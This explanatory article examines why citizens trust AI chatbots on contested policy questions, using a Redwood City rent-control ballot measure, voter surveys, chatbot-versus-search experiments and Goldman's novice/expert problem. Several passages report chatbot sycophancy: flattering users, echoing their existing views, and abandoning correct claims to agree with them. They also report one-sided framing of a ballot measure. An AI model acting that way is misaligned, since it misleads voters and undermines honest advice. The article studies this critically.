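# How citizens come to trust AI advisers on contested policy questions

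## What it means to take an AI's advice on policy

An AI adviser is a conversational AI system, or chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that someone uses for information or recommendations. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and some of them ask about taxes, immigration, candidates and ballot measures. Answers to these questions are harder to check than most. People can test a recipe by cooking it, but someone who asks whether her city should cap rents will usually never find out if the answer was right, and the human experts she might turn to disagree with each other, or she distrusts them. Work on why people believe a chatbot's answer anyway, and whether they should, comes from the philosophy of testimony (what entitles anyone to believe something on another's word), formal models of advice, and a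 fast-growing body of experiments.

### A rent-control measure

On 3 November 2026 voters in Redwood City, California, decided on a rent-control ordinance, Measure E. A voter with no training in economics might have opened a chatbot the weekend before and asked how she should vote. According to Redwood City Pulse's *Redwood City voters to decide on rent control in November* (2026), the ordinance would have capped yearly rent increases at 60% of the rise in local consumer prices or 5%, whichever was lower, where state law allows up to 10%. It would also have rolled rents back to their 29 October 2025 level. Because another state law exempts single-family homes, condominiums and most apartment buildings built after 1995, the measure would have covered about 20% of the city's housing. Supporters said it would let families, older people and essential workers stay in the city. Opponents said that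 rents are high because homes are scarce, and that a cap would discourage building.

Whether to adopt Measure E is a contested policy question. Informed people disagree about what government should do on such questions, usually because they disagree about both facts and values.

The factual part concerns how the cap would affect rents, the supply of homes and the city's budget, on which there is a good deal of evidence. *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024) reviews the studies of rent control, 206 of them according to *Rent Control* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Almost all the studies of controlled homes found lower rents, and most studies of uncontrolled homes found that rents rose. The IEA's *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, a British free-market think tank's summary of the same review, lists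 16 studies of the supply of rental homes. Twelve found a fall, three found no effect, and one, unpublished, found a rise.

Even if the voter accepts all of this, she still does not know how to vote, because the evidence describes gains for some people and losses for others. A tenant in a covered flat keeps a home she could otherwise lose, a newcomer searches longer and pays more, and the owner of an old five-unit building has less to spend on the roof. The value part of the question is how much each of them should count. Post and Bienzeisler (2024) argue in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* that scientific methods can inform a political decision but cannot settle conflicts of values or interests. Their example is closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have protected teachers and harmed students.

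Expert agreement is only a rough guide to which questions are contested. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of language models that stand in for people's preferences, sorts policy issues by whether experts largely agree on them and puts a higher minimum wage among those that lack clear agreement. Studies of rent control's effect on housing supply lean fairly heavily one way, but the policy remains contested. People also don't divide neatly into camps by their values. Isabella Chu, a member of the Redwood City council, called herself "unequivocally pro-renter" but opposed the rent control measure because she expected it to hurt renters.

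In practice, facts and values reach voters already mixed. The city's consultant, Economic & Planning Systems, estimated that the programme would cost $246 to $622 per rental unit per year to run. The ordinance set landlords' fees at $84 or $120, which would leave the city short by $4 million to $10.1 million a year. A volunteer for the campaign objected that these costs were inflated, a factual complaint that better accounting could in principle answer. She also objected that the consultant's presentation left out its own findings on the benefits to renters. Recalculation cannot answer this second objection, because it concerns whose gains and losses belong in the summary.

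A chatbot can make the same kind of choice without writing a single false sentence. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter for the American radio programme found plenty of useful information in Claude's account of a California campaign-finance measure. But Claude summed the measure up as a matter of giving candidates more funding choices, and the reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money. (Chatbots also get plain election facts wrong, which is a separate problem.)

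Post and Bienzeisler name two ways an adviser can handle the mixture. An "epistocrat" presents research as proof that one policy is right. An "honest broker" offers research as an argument for a policy and acknowledges that it covers only part of the problem. They showed Germans news items in which a scientist advised, in one style or the other, on school closures, domestic flights or the shooting of wolves. The honest broker's style raised trust mainly among readers whose preferences the advice challenged most. The advisers were scientists, not chatbots, but the two styles carry over easily. A chatbot acting as an epistocrat would say "the studies show that Measure E is a mistake", while one acting as an honest broker would say "most studies find less rental housing, and you have to weigh that against the security of the tenants who are there now".

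### Why events seldom settle the matter

Voters rarely get much feedback on whether the advice they took on a contested policy question was right. For example, Redwood City rejected Measure E by about 57% to 43%, according to the count in Information Press' *San Mateo County voters back transit tax and school bonds* (2026). Whichever way the vote went, people could observe the city's rents only under that result, not what they would have been under the other.

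Experience elsewhere helps only partly. Massachusetts voters ended rent control in 1994. CBS News' *Rent control in Massachusetts?* (2025) reports that three decades later, campaigners who wanted it back said it would ease the housing crisis, while real-estate groups said it would "unquestionably" make the crisis worse. A vote in 2026 would have made a new test of the policy possible, but the state's highest court struck the question down that June. National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) explains that the court did so because the question exempted religious facilities, and the state constitution bars ballot initiatives that relate to religion.

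The effects of rent control are also open to dispute after a city adopts it, as Santa Ana, in southern California, did in 2021. *New study finds that rents rose faster in Santa Ana’s rent‑controlled units* (2026), a post on the local blog New Santa Ana, reports an analysis by the firm Beacon Economics, paid for by an association of realtors. The analysis found that from 2022 to 2025 rents rose faster in controlled units than in exempt ones, by 1.6 percentage points for one-bedroom flats and 2.6 for two-bedroom flats. But it compares older controlled buildings with newer exempt ones, whose rents could have diverged without the ordinance, and its result differs from those of the many studies in Kholodilin's review that found lower rents in controlled homes. Supporters of rent control therefore have decent reasons to set the result aside, though opponents can still quote it. This dispute concerns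 only the factual part of the voter's decision, and no later rent data could show that she gave the wrong weight to her neighbour's security.

### Trust, reliance and persuasion

When the voter reads the chatbot's answer, she may trust the chatbot, rely on it, or be persuaded by it. She trusts it if she considers it competent and well-meaning enough to believe without checking. She relies on it if she adopts its answer or acts on it. She is persuaded if the answer changes one of her beliefs or attitudes. These often happen together, but each can happen without the others.

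*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which people trusted an AI adviser but its advice had no clear effect on their decisions. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after discussing the decision with ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They rated ChatGPT far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, but these differences could be due to chance. The statistical evidence that advice made no difference was only weak to moderate, and 87% of the chatbot advisers endorsed what the person was already inclined to do, so many participants had no contrary advice to follow.

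A voter can rely on a chatbot's advice without trusting it. With an hour left before the polls close, she might copy its suggestion on Measure E because she has nothing else to go on, while thinking it may well be wrong and forming no view about rents. Something like this may be common. Independent en Español's *¿Puede la IA ayudarte a votar?* reports a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 20% of Americans used AI for matters of politics, elections and voting, while 1% trusted the political information chatbots give. The article does not specify whether respondents rated each source or picked one, and the 1% would be much less striking if they picked one. People who use a chatbot also don't necessarily act on its answers.

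Persuasion on its own is the most ordinary of the three. The voter suspects the chatbot of a slant, but finds its argument that a cap on older flats leaves newcomers queueing sound and ends up less keen on the measure, though she still votes for it for her neighbour's sake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in the laboratory, by having people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot and then showing them the correct answers. Chatbots that had been wrong every time still persuaded participants to accept their answer 21% of the time, compared with 67% for chatbots that had been right every time. In some of those cases participants may have trusted the chatbot anyway, and changing one's answer is also a form of reliance, so the study does not fully separate persuasion from trust and reliance.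 The paper uses "trust" for how often people came round to the chatbot's answer, which is reliance in the terms used here. The literature uses the word loosely, so a finding about "trust" may concern what people think of a chatbot or what they do with its answers.

### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose developers have adjusted billions of internal numbers until it predicts well how a text continues. The training text is vast and varied, and on rent control it will include journal articles, campaign leaflets and landlords' complaints. The developers then ask people to compare possible answers, and tune the model towards the kind these raters prefer. People tend to like agreement, which is one reason for sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it advises. Outsiders can inspect little of this. Rafael Batista,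 a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose the sources the models draw on.

The answer also depends on what the model is given when the voter asks her question. The operator, the company or person running the service, can place instructions called a system prompt ahead of her words, usually out of her sight. In the donation experiment, the system prompt described the lottery and asked the model to keep to the subject. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, used a system prompt to make one model support whatever the user already believed, or argue for a side picked at random. Many chatbots can also search the web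 and write their answer from the pages they retrieve, so the choice of pages matters too. The user's own words also affect the answer. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to their model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries, but in the conversations with participants where it suggested a sum, the average was about £37. A voter who mentions her landlord may therefore get rather different advice on Measure E from one who mentions the flat she lets out.

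### How many people ask, and what for

The most recent American figures come from a survey of 5,273 adults that Pew Research Center ran from 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Eight percent said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those 50 and over. The 8% used chatbots in the following ways.

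| What they were using chatbots to find | Share of those using chatbots for election information |
|---|---|
| Where candidates stand on the issues | 76% |
| Whether things they had heard or read were accurate | 71% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
| Suggestions for how to vote | 40% |
| How to register, or where and how to vote | 40% |

Forty percent of 8% is about 3% of American adults, or several million people. According to Marketplace, the most popular chatbots will not name a candidate to vote for and offer context instead, so these people probably received some kind of comparison. None of the listed uses is specific to ballot measures, and the number of people in the Redwood City voter's position is unknown.

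In an earlier British survey, Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, questioned 2,499 eligible voters in the days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to look into current affairs or political issues, which is 13% of all eligible voters. On a separate question about sources of political information, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television. The 9% is the closer match for the 8% found in the United States two years later, because the question behind the 13% covered current affairs of every kind, so the difference between 13% and 8% is not evidence of a decline.

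Of the British users who had asked chatbots about politics, 87% found the answers accurate and 62% thought the chatbots politically neutral. Luettgau and colleagues contrast this with the many surveys in which most of the public says it distrusts AI, and conclude that stated distrust is a poor guide to what people do. Part of the difference comes from selection, because people who expect bad answers do not ask.

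Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about their trust in chatbots rather than their political use of them. Between 63% and 70% said they trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat on elections, public services, climate change, health and legal matters, though on most topics they trusted experts more. These figures may overstate trust in the country as a whole, because the respondents came from an online panel and 93% of them had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC found that 58% of people nationally had used one.

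NPR's interviews with voters before the midterms show that the attitudes behind such numbers can be mixed. Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. ChatGPT declined to tell him how to vote but offered to examine the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson calls it a "people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever he already favours, but he still felt ready to vote based on what he had learned. Lisa Veldran, a retired city council staffer in Wisconsin, had Gemini make a table comparing two candidates for governor, but wondered who pays for such systems and what they want in return. Tyler Black, who works in software in Nashville, used chatbots to help him choose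 local candidates but not candidates for the House and Senate, and he checked one chatbot's answers against another's. Batista thinks comparing chatbots is better than asking the same one twice, but has seen no evidence that it works.

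## Information overload and the need for shortcuts

Most voters will not spend hours on a ballot as Adam Johnson did, and the economist Anthony Downs argued that a self-interested voter has little reason to. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), he reasoned that voters should keep reading about politics only while another hour is worth the time and effort, and that they should stop early because one vote hardly ever changes a result. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. Downs expected these voters to leave much of the work to others whose goals resemble their own, such as newspapers, parties and experts.

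### A sum for Measure E

The Redwood City voter's expected gain from reading about Measure E is p × B × g, where p is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is how much better off she would be under the better result, and g is how much reading raises her chance of voting for that result. Reading is worthwhile if this gain is greater than the value of the time and effort it takes.

Suppose 25,000 other people vote, and she expects between 40% and 60% of them to vote yes, with every share in that range equally likely. There are then about 5,000 possible totals of yes votes, from 10,000 to 15,000. Her vote matters only if the others split evenly, which is one of those totals, so p is about 1 in 5,000. Suppose also that the better result is worth $2,000 to her over the years, and that five hours of reading would raise her chance of picking it from 60% to 80%. The reading is then worth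 $2,000 × 0.2 ÷ 5,000, or 8 cents, but it costs her $100 if she values her time at $20 an hour.

These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to change the answer. The five hours would be worth spending only if the better result were worth at least $2.5 million to her. A chatbot that advised her equally well in five minutes would lower that figure to about $42,000, which is still far more than most tenants could hope to gain from a rent cap, so a purely selfish voter would not bother to ask the chatbot either.

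The usual objection to Downs is that people do inform themselves, because they have other motives. Some feel a duty not to vote carelessly on something that affects their neighbours. Others follow politics as they might follow a sport, and Downs himself allowed that people pick up political information for free or for entertainment.

Concern for other people also changes the calculation, as Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued about the decision to vote in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). If the voter cares about each of Redwood City's roughly 80,000 residents as much as about herself, and thinks the better result is worth an average of $100 per resident, B becomes $8 million and the five hours are worth $320. This makes reading worthwhile for a public-spirited voter, though the case is weaker for Measure E than for, say, clean water. A rent cap takes from landlords part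 of what it gives to tenants, so the average gain could be small, and its size depends on how much she thinks each group should count.

### More to read than anyone can use

Duty might persuade the voter to spend an evening studying the question, but she still won't have a month to spare. Herbert Simon pointed out in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information overload means having more relevant information than a person can process in the time available. A voter studying rent control soon reaches that point. Reading the 206 studies in Kholodilin's review at an hour each would take her more than five working weeks, and she would still have to read the ordinance and the consultant's report.

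People with too much to read tend to search differently as well as less. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist John Payne asked people to choose an apartment from descriptions they could uncover one item at a time. When there were two apartments, people looked at about the same information on each. When there were more, they rejected some after checking one or two features and compared only the rest. This saves a lot of effort, but people can end up discarding the best apartment because of its first listed flaw.

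Researchers disagree about whether more information makes decisions worse. Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn reported in 1974 that shoppers with more information about brands felt more satisfied but made choices that fit their own stated preferences less well. J. Edward Russo re-examined the data the same year and concluded that more information had helped. A 2004 review by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis of research in management, accounting and marketing describes a common pattern in which decisions improve with information up to a point and then get worse. That point varies with the person, the task and the time available, so the pattern can't be used to work out how much a voter should read.

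The best evidence about ballots comes from San Diego County, where the same contest appears at different positions on different people's ballots because the number of local contests varies. Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson used this variation in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (2016). They found that the more decisions voters had already faced, the more often they skipped a contest, voted for the status quo or picked the first candidate listed. They estimated that 6% of the ballot propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing without this fatigue. Decision fatigue differs slightly from information overload, but a Californian voter with a long ballot is likely to experience both.

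### Voting by cue

Voting no out of fatigue is a poor shortcut, but there are better ones. A political shortcut is a simple cue, such as a party label or an endorsement, that a voter uses in place of detailed information. Bertrall Ross, a law professor at Berkeley, considers a shortcut good if people who rely on it probably make the choice they would have made with full information.

Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) is the classic study of effective voting shortcuts. In November 1988 Californians faced five long, technical and competing measures on insurance reform. Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, and asked what they knew about the measures and who supported them. Voters who knew little about the contents but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like the well-informed, while voters who knew neither the contents nor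 the industry's position voted differently.

The shortcut works because the voter knows something about the source as well as its recommendation. If she thinks that insurers want higher premiums and she wants lower ones, their support for a measure is a reason to oppose it, whatever its details. Lupia's evidence is a survey, so people who knew the industry's position may also have differed from the rest in ways he did not measure. The shortcut also requires an unambiguous cue. A Redwood City tenant who learned that landlords opposed Measure E might have decided to support it, but the opposition of Isabella Chu, the pro-renter council member, would have given her a reason to oppose it.

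Shortcuts can mislead the people who need them most. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran mock presidential campaigns in which participants looked up candidates on a computer, voted, and later saw fuller information that showed whether they had picked the candidate who suited them best. They reported in 2001 that using shortcuts generally made politically sophisticated participants more likely to choose correctly and novices less likely to. A novice may not know what an endorsement implies, or when a candidate departs from the party's usual line.

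Party loyalty causes a different error. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told them which party supported it. The students tended to take their party's position, even when it conflicted with their usual views, and believed they were judging the proposal on its content. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, argues that polarisation has made this more common in the United States. He says party labels and media endorsements increasingly signal which side people belong to and are becoming less useful for working out which policies would serve them.

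Individual mistakes would matter less if they cancelled out, with as many people wrongly voting yes as wrongly voting no. Ross doubts that this happens when inequality and polarisation lead more people into error. Mistakes don't cancel out if a single misleading cue pushes many voters the same way.

### What a chatbot changes

Ross thinks a large language model could guide voters as party labels once did, and perhaps do it better, because it can sift a great deal of material and relate it to one person's needs. This depends, he says, on regulation and on people having good reason to trust the system. An endorsement gives the Redwood City voter only a yes or a no, while a chatbot can tell her in a minute whether the measure covers her building, what it would do to her rent and what each campaign claims, and then answer her next question. For someone who would otherwise have guessed, this could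 be a large improvement.

Lupia's voters could interpret the insurers' advice because they knew what the insurers wanted, but a voter who consults a chatbot has no comparable knowledge of the chatbot or the company behind it.

She may also see less disagreement. A page of search results on rent control is likely to list a tenants' union next to a landlords' association, and she can see that they disagree without opening either link. A chatbot may well describe the same dispute, but it sets the wording and how much space each side gets. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that even an answer that lists several perspectives exposes readers to less disagreement than independent sources would, and that people who get used to such answers gradually stop questioning them. Her article is an opinion piece with no new data on either point.

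Some evidence suggests that AI answers vary less than the pages they replace. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 Google queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million results. They compared ordinary results with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google writes with a language model and usually places above its links. The AI results had less varied text in every category of query, and they linked less often to little-visited websites and to sources with high credibility ratings. But Google's summaries are not conversations, and less varied text does not necessarily leave out an opposing side. A summary that fairly described both campaigns over Measure E could still count as less varied than ten web pages.

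Aral and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that address the worry more directly. People who used a conversational system asked for and read a narrower set of views than people who used a search engine, and an opinionated system tended to strengthen the views they already held. If millions of voters consult a few chatbots that give similar answers, the voters' mistakes would also be less likely to cancel out.

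### Trials of chatbots against search

The most direct test of whether voters end up knowing less is a set of randomised trials by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,858 British participants in total. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. The true statements came from reports by think tanks of differing political leanings. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

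Researching a topic raised people's belief in true statements and lowered their belief in false ones, by about as much with a chatbot as with search. On the statistical model's scale, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and the chatbot's advantage over search was 0.02. Chatbot users were slightly quicker, averaging 17.9 minutes against 19.8 for search users. Research also moved people's political opinions in a progressive direction, by similar amounts with both tools.

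Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge "to the same extent" as search, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, and they had decided beforehand to treat only differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Chatbots could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. A large loss of knowledge from using chatbots instead of search looks unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

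In further trials with 1,711 people, using system prompts to make GPT-4o agree with the user or argue for one side made no detectable difference to what people believed about the statements. The persuasive version was instructed to use only accurate information, so the trials did not test a chatbot that lies.

The trials also measured only part of what the Redwood City voter needs. Typical statements concerned the imprisonment rate in England and Wales or the cost of housing asylum seekers, and knowing such facts helps only with the factual part of a policy question. Parts of the answer key are also debatable. For example, it marks as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, though some researchers have claimed this. Both tools have changed since the trials, when the search engine had no AI summaries and the chatbots could not search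 the web.

In *Search or Chat?* (2026), Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and two colleagues studied arguments instead of facts. They had 194 people each research one of four debated claims, such as that governments should ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against the claim before and after their research, and explained their own position. Search users listed 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users listed 2.77. Search users' explanations scored 2.85 out of 4 for coherence and for mentioning more than one perspective, and chatbot users' scored 2.82. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study could detect only fairly large differences, and most participants were highly educated people living in South Africa. Chatbot users took longer, 479 seconds against 329. This is the opposite of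 the British result, so the time a chatbot saves probably depends on the task and on how much text it produces.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports a much larger project, seven experiments with 10,462 people run by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania. This project did find that people who learned from a language model's summary developed shallower knowledge than people who worked through web links, and they later wrote shorter, more generic advice on the subject. According to PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, the difference remained when both groups saw identical facts, and when both used Google but only one group saw an AI Overview. This suggests that people learn something by finding and assembling the material themselves.

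Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* mentions two topics, growing vegetables and living healthily, and most people have no side to defend on either. Still, the British trials do not contradict the American ones, because someone can learn to recognise a true statement about rents without being able to explain the case for or against capping them. On present evidence, a voter who uses a chatbot instead of searching probably loses little factual knowledge but may lose some understanding.

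### Whether people check less

Aral and colleagues report two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. If the model is usually right, a voter's average accuracy can hide this overreliance.

Several studies of Google measure whether people leave the results page for another site, which is close to measuring whether they check what they read. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits. The comparison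 is observational, and Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of query, such as questions. But the gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the type of query and for each person's habits.

A field experiment found that the overviews themselves cause much of the drop. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension silently deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space, while 396 saw Google as usual. (The rest used Google's conversational search, and so many of them dropped out or got round it that their results are only suggestive.)

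| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search (excluding advertisements) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. More than 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have been acting to please the researchers. Participants whose overviews were removed rated their searches no worse than the others did. Clicks fell only when the overview was at the top of the page.

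People can click less without checking less. Without an overview, people often need the first click just to get an answer, and they check that answer only if they then open another source. People without overviews made well under one click per search, so many of them cannot have compared sources either. The experiment shows that people given a ready-made answer open the pages behind it less often, but not how many would have used those pages to check it. Agarwal and Sen have also not yet separated political searches from searches for recipes or opening hours.

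Studies find that chatbot users also rarely check sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several conversational systems and found that ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, yet they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for a system whose references were less accurate. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) repeatedly stressed that they wanted sources, but sometimes found following the links too much effort.

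The remedy is to make AI answers easier to check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who had access to the evidence behind an AI system's fact-checks judged those fact-checks successfully, whatever kind of explanation came with them. The explanations did not necessarily make people accept wrong verdicts. Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* suggested that chatbots quote the relevant passage from each source beside the answer. That would let the Redwood City voter confirm in seconds that most studies found a fall in rental housing, but it would not alert her to an argument that the chatbot had left out. Aral and colleagues propose that AI search services also mark claims on which reputable sources disagree, which would restore some of what she could once see from a list of links.

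## How a layperson can tell which expert to believe

A voter who learns that experts disagree still has to decide which to believe. Suppose one economist tells her that Measure E would shrink the supply of rental homes, and another tells her that it would not, because the ordinance exempts new buildings. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard philosophical version of this problem, in which a novice hears two people who claim expertise contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to judge between them.

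The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that she can have reasons of a different kind. Even if she cannot follow the optimist's case about rental supply, she may have grounds for thinking that the optimist's reasons are better than the pessimist's.

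Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and which people hold which views, but may be wrong about the main question. A chatbot could easily be an expert on rent control in this weaker sense, since it can describe Kholodilin's review and the disputes around it. It is less clear what reason the voter could have to treat it as an expert in the stronger sense.

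Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### The arguments

The voter can check some of what the economists say. If the pessimist says that the ordinance limits yearly rent increases to 5%, she can read the ordinance. Goldman calls such statements exoteric. But the argument will also depend on esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess, such as how many owners would sell rather than rent under a cap. Even if she accepted these statements, she could not tell how strongly they support the conclusion.

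The layperson can still watch how the two experts argue. If the pessimist answers each of the optimist's points, and the optimist never answers the pessimist's, Goldman thinks she may take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the pessimist knows more. He puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. Levy (2024) is more sceptical in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters, and points out that an industry can hire people who argue well.

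A smooth reply is even weaker evidence of expertise when it comes from a chatbot, which can answer almost any objection at once and in good prose, whether or not the answer is sound. Usually no opponent is in the conversation to point out its mistakes. If the voter raises objections herself, a sycophantic chatbot may drop a correct claim to agree with her, and she would learn nothing about rents from winning the argument.

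### When agreement counts

If she can't judge the arguments, the voter might count heads. Goldman thinks the number of experts on each side can matter a good deal, but only if they did not simply copy each other. His argument uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Let H be the hypothesis that the cap would reduce rental housing. If expert X says that H is true, the ratio is

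P(X says H, if H is true) ÷ P(X says H, if H is false).

Suppose an expert would make a claim 70% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A voter who started at even odds and then heard the expert make the claim should think it about 2.33 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 70%.

When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, she should multiply her odds again, this time by

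P(Y says H, if X says it and H is true) ÷ P(Y says H, if X says it and H is false).

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, he will agree whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y echoes X only 80% of the time, as long as he does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement is evidence only if he had some chance of catching X's mistake, for instance because he collected his own data or tested X's reasons before accepting them.

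The difference that independence makes grows quickly with the number of sources, as some invented figures show. Five economists who reached H by separate routes, each as reliable as X, give a combined ratio of 2.33 to the fifth power, or about 69. Now suppose the voter instead asks five chatbots, the first of which is as reliable as X. They share much of their training text, so each further chatbot repeats the earlier answer 90% of the time if that answer is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Each of the other four multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125.

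| Five sources that all say H | Combined ratio | Probability of H, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Economists who worked independently | 69 | 99% |
| Chatbots trained on overlapping text | 3.7 | 79% |
| Exact copies of one source | 2.3 | 70% |

On these figures, two independent economists who denied H would outweigh all five chatbots and lower the probability of H to about 41%. Goldman makes the same point about human experts, arguing that a smaller group can carry more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

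The result for the chatbots depends heavily on how often they share mistakes. If each repeated a wrong answer only 50% of the time, the combined ratio would be about 24 and the probability 96%. The voter can't tell from the answers which figure is closer to the truth. This is the difficulty with checking one chatbot against another, as Tyler Black did in Nashville. She learns that at least one chatbot is wrong if they contradict each other, but she may learn very little if they agree.

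Human experts' views are often not independent either. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent until she has reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field very often take their views from the same few colleagues. The many studies in Kholodilin's review are more independent to the extent that they use data from different places, but a flaw in a method they all share would affect them all.

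In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion could matter because followers choose whom to follow. If Y is good at spotting sound economists, the voter can learn something about X from Y's decision to follow X, even if Y never looks at the data.

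Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective, and argues that a group of experts benefits from both. Chatbots from rival companies are independent in the first sense, since none consults another before it answers. But they may have much the same perspective, because they learned from much the same text.

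### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate in economics certifies that the holder has mastered the methods and basic facts that established economists accept. Credentials would help the voter dismiss someone who had never studied housing, but the pessimist and the optimist may well both have doctorates. A chatbot has no degree, and the nearest equivalent is its score on published tests. A high score in mathematics or coding is only indirect evidence that it is reliable on rent control.

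Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This can happen without anyone lying, because interests can also affect which questions researchers ask and how they read the results. If the pessimist works for landlords and the optimist has no stake, the voter has a reason to prefer the optimist. But often both have a stake, or a whole profession shares a bias. A shared bias is very hard for a novice to detect, and it also makes the profession's agreement weaker evidence.

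The interest behind a chatbot has an unusual shape. OpenAI or Google probably gains little from higher or lower rents in Redwood City, but each company gains from customers who enjoy the conversation and come back. Unlike the insurers' bias in Lupia's study, a bias towards pleasing the user has no fixed direction. It points towards whatever she already thinks, so a tenant and her landlord would have to correct the same chatbot in opposite directions. (Formal models of advice also cover advisers whose interests the listener does not know at all.)

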